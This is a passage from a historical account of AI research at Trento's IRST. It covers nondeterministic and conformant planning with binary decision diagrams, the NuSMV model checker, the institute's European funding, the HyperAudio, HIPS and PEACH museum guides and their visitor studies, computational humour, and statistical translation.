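| Kind of plan | Requirement | In temporal logic | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one run reaches the goal | EF goal | Throw the block |
| Strong | Every run reaches the goal | AF goal | None exists |
| Strong cyclic | From every state the plan can lead to, some run reaches the goal | AG EF goal | Grasp until the block is in the gripper, then place it |

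In the third column, E means "on some run", A "on every run", F "at some point" and G "at every point".

The planner looks for a strong plan by working backwards from the goal. It keeps a set X of states from which success is certain, which at first contains only the goal. At each step it adds every state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in X. In the example, X starts as {shelf}, and the planner adds "gripper" because placing the block always puts it on the shelf. It cannot add "table", because grasping may leave the block on the table and throwing may leave it on the floor, and neither state is in X. X stops growing without including the starting state, so no strong plan exists.

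To find a strong cyclic plan, the planner can start with every available action in every state and repeatedly discard choices that could lead to a state with no route to the goal. It first discards throwing the block, which may end up on the floor, where the goal can no longer be reached. It keeps grasping as an option because the robot can try again after a failure. The resulting plan is to grasp the block when it is on the table and place it when it is in the gripper.

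This plan could run forever. In *Automatic OBDD-based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998) therefore guaranteed success only on the assumption that a possible exit from the loop will eventually occur. If each grasp has an independent one-in-two chance of working, the probability of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the probability of endless failure is zero. If the block is glued to the table, the assumption is false and the robot will keep trying. The planner cannot detect this, because in its model grasping sometimes works.

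The 1998 planner looked for a plan that was sure to succeed and resorted to trial and error only if there was none. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso and colleagues, 1999) defined strong cyclic plans in temporal logic. It also proved that its algorithm finds such a plan whenever one exists, and otherwise stops and reports failure.

### Large sets of states

The backward search would be of little use if the planner had to list states one by one, because a world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ states, more than a million, and each further fact doubles the number. The IRST planners stored sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant had introduced in 1986. Such a diagram is a chart of yes-or-no tests, always in the same order, that merges identical parts and leaves out tests that make no difference. The gripper holds the block in 524,288 of these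 states, but the diagram for that set needs only one test. The planner can combine whole diagrams in a single operation, so it can find in one step every state that has an action leading safely into X.

By the early 1990s, Jerry Burch and colleagues had used this technique to verify hardware systems with 10²⁰ states. It does not always work so well, because the size of a diagram depends on how regular the set is and on the order of the tests, and some sets have no small diagram in any order.

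IRST's planner, MBP (Model Based Planner), used these methods. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues reported that it compared well with the leading planners of 2003 in speed and in the range of problems it could express. The group made a stronger claim for a related program, CMBP, which dealt with conformant planning. In this kind of planning, the robot has no sensors and may not know where it starts. For example, a robot somewhere in a corridor of ten cells is certain to reach the left end by moving left nine times, provided it stays put whenever it meets the wall. The planner has to keep track of every place the robot might be, and even this short corridor has 1,023 possible sets of places.

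Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, tested CMBP against three other planners, CGP, QBFPLAN and GPT. They used all the problems that came with those systems and added some of their own. CMBP was faster on every problem where a comparison was possible, sometimes by orders of magnitude. This is more convincing than a test using only problems chosen at IRST, but benchmark results provide little evidence of how CMBP would have performed with a robot in a real building. The planners no longer relied on one unrealistic assumption of the blocks world, though the 1998 paper still used a robot picking up a block as its example of trial and error.

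Researchers elsewhere soon took up the approach. Jensen and Veloso's *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2000) presented a planner for several agents that included the strong and strong cyclic algorithms from Trento. MBP later lost its lead in speed on some problems to NDP, a system that used classical planners to solve problems with uncertain outcomes. NDP was much faster at robot navigation and in a blocks world with unreliable actions, but MBP did better on a problem about a hunter chasing prey, where its decision diagrams were more compact.

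Planners of this newer kind typically work as if an action's outcome could be chosen, find a plan on that basis, and then repair it for the outcomes they left out. Short plans that depend on luck can repeatedly mislead them. In the block example, throwing takes one action while grasping and placing takes two, so such a planner would probably try throwing first. Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues (2021) set out to fix this weakness in *Safe-Planner*, which still aimed to find strong cyclic plans.

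### NuSMV

The group also built NuSMV, a model checker for general use, as a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It reimplemented and extended SMV, the Carnegie Mellon program that was the first to base model checking on decision diagrams. Cimatti, Edmund Clarke, Fausto Giunchiglia and Roveri presented NuSMV in 1999 at the field's main conference. Clarke was one of the inventors of model checking. The conference met in Trento that year as part of a federation of logic conferences that Giunchiglia chaired.

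A NuSMV user describes a system in the program's input language and states the properties the system should have. If a property fails, the program normally produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. For the robot that keeps grasping until it succeeds, the claim that the block always reaches the shelf would fail, and the counterexample would be an endless series of failed grasps. The user can exclude runs that stay in this loop forever, which makes the claim true.

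Version 2 followed in 2002, with the universities of Genoa and Trento as additional partners. It added a second checking method, which turns the question "is there an error within *k* steps?" into one large logical formula and passes it to a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. The method often finds short counterexamples in systems whose decision diagrams would be too large. The partners released version 2 as open source, so other researchers could modify it.

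FBK has since extended NuSMV into nuXmv, which can also check systems with infinitely many states. FBK's profile page *Luciano Serafini*, which includes news from April 2026, describes multi-context systems as an active line of research and lists uses in databases, the Semantic Web and multi-agent systems.

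## European projects, museum guides and European AI bodies, 1984–2007

Stock directed IRST from September 1997 until the end of 2001, while still running his own division. During those years IRST more than tripled its competitive funding and joined 26 projects in a single European research programme. Its best-known applied work of the period was a series of electronic museum guides, which adapted ALFresco's ideas from desktop computers for use in the galleries.

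### Competing for money

According to Stock's CV, published by FBK, IRST had five divisions while he was director. His own, Cognitive Technologies and Communication, worked on language and interfaces. Automated Reasoning worked on planning and model checking, and Interactive Sensory Systems on speech and vision. The other two, Microsystems and Physical-Chemical Properties of Surfaces, were closer to the materials science IRST had begun with. IRST had about a hundred scientists, more than Stringa had planned for 1990, but only twenty technicians. Project money supported about fifty additional young researchers, who made up about a third of the people doing research.

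Stock's division had competed for European funding since 1993. It led GIST, which generated instructions for citizens in several languages, and took part in CHARADE, which planned the response to woodland fires. A follow-up, CARICA, worked with firefighters to test case-based reasoning, in which a program looks for similar past cases and adapts what people did then. TAMIC let people ask for public records in ordinary language, and had a prototype at the national pension institute in Trento. These projects had narrower aims than using a robot to receive guests, and each had an obvious customer.

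The CV gives these figures for the whole institute, in millions of euros:

| | Total costs | Income won in competition | Share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | – | under 2 | – |
| 1998 | about 9 | over 3 | about a third |
| 1999 | about 9 | 3.5 | about 39% |
| 2000 | about 11 | over 5 | about 45% |
| 2001 | about 14 | over 7 | about half |

Between 1998 and 2001 annual costs rose by about 5 million euros and competitive income by about 4 million, so competitive income covered most of IRST's growth. IRST had passed the 30% that Stringa once hoped to earn by 1990, though he had meant sales to industry. Stock's figure combines industrial contracts, European projects and "special projects", without a breakdown. It may include some provincial money, because the Province helped fund at least one specially funded project, TICCA, on software agents that communicate and cooperate.

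European grants did not end IRST's dependence on the Province either. They normally covered half of a project's costs, and the provincial grant was the obvious source for the rest.

The 26 projects belonged to the Fifth Framework Programme, the European Union's research funding programme for 1998–2002. FBK's profile page *Oliviero Stock* gives the number of proposals as 55, a success rate of 47%. That is a good rate for any institute, but it partly reflects the quality of IRST's partners, since IRST coordinated some of these projects and was a partner in others. Stock also advised the European Commission on the work plans of the Fourth, Fifth and Sixth Framework Programmes, which must have given him a fair idea of what the Commission wanted to fund.

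### HyperAudio and HIPS

HIPS (Hyper-Interaction within Physical Space) ran from 1997 to 2000, with a coordinator in Siena. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, it aimed to let people navigate a physical space and a related information space at the same time. IRST contributed its experience with HyperAudio, a smaller guide for natural science museums that it had begun in 1997.

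A HyperAudio visitor carried an Apple MessagePad, an early palmtop computer, and wore headphones with an infrared receiver positioned under the chin. Petrelli and Not (2005), in *User-centred Design of Flexible Hypermedia for a Mobile Guide*, described how the guide turned movement into a commentary:

1. An emitter at each exhibit or doorway continuously sent out its own code. The receiver picked up signals only from the front, so the code indicated both where the visitor was and which way they were facing.
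2. The program ignored rapid changes of signal. If the visitor had really moved on, it broke off any commentary about the previous object but let a general one finish.
3. It then chose short units of text about the new object. It left out those the visitor had already heard and preferred subjects that seemed to interest them.
4. Finally, it adjusted the wording so that the units sounded like one continuous talk.

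In the last step, the program chose among alternatives that an author had written in advance. One unit could open with or without "like the lizard you saw previously", then refer to "the salamander", "this salamander" or "it", and add that the animal is cold-blooded. These choices gave six versions of the sentence. The program used "this" only if the visitor was facing the animal, and mentioned the lizard only if the visitor had seen it.

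The model of the visitor's interests was much simpler than ALFresco's, with a yes or no for each concept. Staying in front of an object for more than two seconds after the commentary ended counted as a yes, and stopping the commentary counted as a no. IRST had intended to use a network of weighted scores, but used the simple version because a palmtop could process it quickly enough to keep up with someone walking.

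HIPS made the approach more precise with a model of the room that distinguished nearby objects ("this is") from those further off ("in front of you") and also handled objects beside or behind the visitor. The German research centre GMD modelled the visitor's interests and knowledge, the University of Siena worked on location, and IRST worked on the text units and the rules for combining them. In *Adapting the museum a no-intrusive user modeling approach*, Marti, Rizzo and colleagues (1999) classified visitors by how they moved through the museum, and HIPS used this kind of information to decide how long a commentary should be. A version for the Museo Civico in Siena covered 31 exhibits with 170 units, which needed 344 audio files because of the alternative wordings. Writing and checking so much text was a serious obstacle to using such guides widely, and IRST built an editing program to reduce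 the work.

### What visitors wanted

The HyperAudio team built a first working prototype in spring 1997 and then surveyed museum visitors to guide its redesign. Between October and December 1997, staff at three natural science museums asked visitors on their way out to fill in a 26-question questionnaire, and collected 250 responses. Age, education and profession did not usefully predict how people visit a museum, though the team had expected to use them to choose a suitable starting profile for each visitor.

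Company mattered more to visitors, as only 8% preferred to visit alone and 42% preferred to come with their family. About 68% had been to the museum before, and they stayed longer and came to see particular objects. Guides were popular, but 53% liked a human guide best and only 7% preferred a technological one.

In response to the survey, IRST replaced the planned personal profile with a few questions about the visit, such as whether it was the person's first and how much time they had. It also made the guide start talking automatically, so that people who disliked technology would not have to operate it. These changes were reasonable, but a dislike of devices could equally have been a reason not to build the guide.

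The HIPS partners repeated the exercise at four art museums and historic buildings in Norway, Germany and Italy, and held discussions with curators, art experts and custodians. At these sites, 39% of respondents preferred to come with a partner and 19% with family. Human guides received 13% of the answers about preferred support, far less than in the science museums, and audio guides received 4%. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical and the HIPS questionnaire allowed several answers. It still suggests that a guide designed for families looking at reptiles would need changes to suit couples looking at paintings.

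Both surveys asked what people wanted before they had used the guides. HyperAudio never had a formal evaluation with users. By the time the final prototype was ready, Apple had discontinued the MessagePad, and IRST could show the guide only in a small mock museum on its own premises. Petrelli and Not recalled that people there were impressed and hardly noticed the device, but the two had designed the guide themselves.

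HIPS was difficult to evaluate partly because it was hard to decide what to measure. Marti and Lanzi (2001), in *"I Enjoyed That This Much!" Techniques for Measuring Usability in Leisure-Oriented Applications*, pointed out that most leisure activities have no fixed goal. Timing a task such as filing a document can help show how usable office software is, but a museum visitor who spends twenty minutes in front of one fresco may be enjoying it. Marti and Lanzi developed an evaluation method around the HIPS guide that took account of emotion, culture and context.

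### PEACH

Soon after HIPS ended, Stock (2001) announced a new project in *Language-Based Interfaces and their Application for Cultural Tourism*. It would combine IRST's research on language, software agents, sensory systems and virtual environments. The idea was close to the one behind MAIA, with a museum guide in place of the robot. The project, PEACH (Personal Experience with Active Cultural Heritage), ran from 2001 to 2005 with a budget of 5.248 million euros. It involved four of IRST's divisions and DFKI, the German AI research centre, in Saarbrücken.

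The main prototype was for the Torre Aquila, a tower in Trento's Buonconsiglio Castle that has frescoes of the months of the year. *Adaptive, intelligent presentation of information for the museum visitor in PEACH* (Stock, Zancanaro and colleagues, 2007) described a visit that began at a large screen, where animated characters introduced themselves. A visitor who chose the painter would hear more about technique and restoration, and one who chose the aristocratic lady more about medieval life. The chosen character then moved to the visitor's handheld computer.

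The guide's commentaries were short films that it assembled from still photographs of the frescoes. It zoomed in on each detail as the voice described it, panned between details to suggest that the subject was continuing, and usually faded when the subject changed. The films were meant to help people find small figures in a picture nearly three metres high without repeatedly looking down at the screen and up again.

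Visitors could rate each film on a "like-o-meter", a scale running from a sad face to a smiling one. As in ALFresco, interest in one topic also affected the scores of related topics. In one scenario, a visitor likes the hunters in the January fresco. The guide's knowledge base classes them as peasants at work, so her scores for peasants and social class rise along with her score for hunting. When she stops a film about the blacksmith in February, her scores for blacksmiths, weapons and peasants fall. If she then shows interest in the ladies watching a tournament, the painter tells her that, unlike the ladies she saw in January, these have lost all their original paint. At the exit, a printer produces a personal report of the visit, arranged by theme.

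Locating people inside a small tower was difficult. Infrared was precise, but visitors had to point the device at the beacon. Radio tags worked without a clear line of sight but gave no direction, and Wi-Fi positioning was unreliable in small rooms. The team combined several kinds of sensor. It also developed a way for visitors to point a camera at a detail, which the program identified by comparing the picture with stored images.

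### Trying PEACH with visitors

The largest trial described by Stock and colleagues used a working guide with the like-o-meter but without the animated characters. They recruited 143 visitors at the castle entrance by offering a free ticket, and analysed the answers of the 110 who completed the questionnaires. Participants generally felt in control, found the guide easy to use and said they would use one again. The published scores are standardised so that every average is zero, which means they show how groups differed but not how strongly people agreed.

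Visitors aged 48 or over were keener than younger visitors to use the guide again, although they were less likely to understand the like-o-meter. Stock and colleagues found this encouraging and suggested that older people were pleasantly surprised.

They also found that visitors used the like-o-meter between two and eight times each. The 35 who used it most, averaging 5.8 ratings, were older than the rest and less likely to have understood what the faces were for. The guide therefore received the most ratings per person from the visitors whose ratings it was most likely to misinterpret. Visitors still said they were satisfied, so they may have been enjoying the films more than the adaptation.

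The trial could not separate the two, because everyone used the adaptive version. Stock and colleagues also chose not to compare PEACH with ordinary audio guides, because a prototype with limited content would be at a disadvantage. This is a fair reason for delaying the comparison, but without it the trial could not show whether a museum would have gained anything by replacing its audio guides.

Some smaller studies did compare alternatives. In one, 42 participants followed a presentation that moved between a public screen and personal devices, with an animated character, an animated symbol or no guidance to direct their attention from one to the other. What they remembered did not differ significantly between the three versions, but 57% preferred the character, 24% no guidance and 7% the symbol. The best evidence that any part of PEACH worked as its designers intended comes from another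 study, in which people looked back and forth between the handheld screen and the fresco significantly less often when the films used camera movements than with a standard multimedia presentation.

A study of attitudes found that conscientious people tended to dislike letting the guide start by itself, which was IRST's default in HyperAudio. A preliminary study of the printed reports suggested that personal details could strengthen a visitor's feeling of "being watched". Stock and colleagues never evaluated the complete system, and thought that doing so would require a new method and results collected over a long time. Their paper won a prize as the best published that year in *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*.

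### Humour and statistical translation

Stock also coordinated HAHAcronym, which his CV describes as the first European project on computational humour. Its prototype produced ironic acronyms. It could turn "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" into "Mythical Institute of Theology", keeping the initials. The joke relies on the incongruity between religion and technology, and a program can look for such pairs using a dictionary that labels words by subject. Acronyms are a good starting point for computational humour because they are short and the initials limit the choice of words.

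HAHAcronym, like ALFresco, relied on knowledge that people had organised by hand. Meanwhile, language research was moving to statistical methods, in which a program learns from large collections of text. FACILE, a European project of 1996–1998 in Stock's division, had combined detailed linguistic analysis with simpler methods to extract information from documents. IRST's speech researchers were already used to probabilities, and some moved into translation.

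Statistical translation programs of this period learned from texts in two languages. They counted how often phrases corresponded and used the counts to propose translations of a new sentence. A second component, the language model, learned only from text in the target language and scored how natural each proposal sounded. The program chose the translation with the best combined score.

Moses, released as open source and presented in 2007, became the standard research program of this kind. Philipp Koehn of the University of Edinburgh led the work, and his co-authors included Marcello Federico and Nicola Bertoldi of IRST. Federico had earlier worked on spoken commands for IRST's robots. Moses could use IRST's language-model software, and could translate speech by considering several possible words at each point instead of first choosing a single transcription. Stock's island parser had dealt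 with the same uncertainty in 1988 with a hand-written grammar. IRST was one of several contributors, and other researchers could use and test its technical contribution.

### Offices in European AI

ECCAI, the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence, is a federation of national societies and is now called EurAI. A research institute could not be a member, so IRST never had a seat. Stock sat there for Italy, first for the AI group of the Italian computing association AICA and from 1988 to 2003 for the Italian AI society, AI*IA. His CV lists these offices:

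| Years | Office | Stock's employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1988 | Secretary of ECCAI | CNR until January 1988, then IRST |
| 1990–1992 | Vice-president of ECCAI | IRST |
| 1992–1994 | Chairman of ECCAI | IRST |
| 1992–1995 | President of AI*IA (two terms) | IRST |
| 1996 | President of the Association for Computational Linguistics | IRST |

Stock was already secretary of ECCAI four years before he moved to Trento, so his European reputation predated his work at IRST. His later offices are better evidence of IRST's standing, because by then he was leading a large group there and publishing its work. His presidency of the Association for Computational Linguistics, an international society, also shows that his reputation extended beyond Italy and the committees of European AI.

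In 1999 ECCAI made Stock one of its first Fellows. The citation mentions "pioneering work" and "outstanding service" to the European AI community, so the fellowship partly rewarded the offices he had held and is not wholly separate evidence. The citation for his 2006 fellowship of the American AI association also includes his service, but lists his research on computational linguistics, intelligent interfaces and humour first.

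Giunchiglia also became an ECCAI Fellow. He was president of the organisation that runs KR, the main conference on knowledge representation, from 2002 to 2004, and of IJCAI, which runs the leading international AI conference, from 2005 to 2007. His research at IRST had helped to build his reputation, but the University of Trento deserves at least as much credit for these presidencies, since he had been a full professor there for several years by then.

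Such positions show that colleagues elsewhere knew and trusted these two researchers. They are much weaker evidence about the other hundred or so scientists, and a society may choose an officer for being a good organiser or because it is a particular country's turn. DFKI's appointment of Stock to its scientific advisory board from 2004 is perhaps stronger evidence, since a leading centre had reason to choose someone whose judgement it valued. DFKI had also just worked with him for three years on PEACH.

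### From ITC to FBK

A provincial research reform passed in 2005 replaced ITC with the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, which began work in March 2007. The change of legal form did not interrupt the research. A 3.541 million euro project on cultural visits and mobile education, with the University of Haifa and other partners, started under ITC in 2006 and continued under the foundation until 2009. It was part of a longer collaboration that extended the museum guides to small groups. This work included a presentation in which visitors followed a drama together and a café table designed to encourage them to discuss what they had seen. The researchers tried some of these ideas at the Hecht archaeological museum in Haifa.

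Stock's group also continued its work on humour, generating newspaper headlines in 2016 and parodies of song lyrics in 2017. From 2012 to 2017 he directed a project on persuasive technology and its ethics. Research on model checking and multi-context systems continued as well, so most of IRST's main lines of AI research, apart from the robot, outlived the institute. FBK still lists Stock as a Senior Fellow of "FBK-irst".
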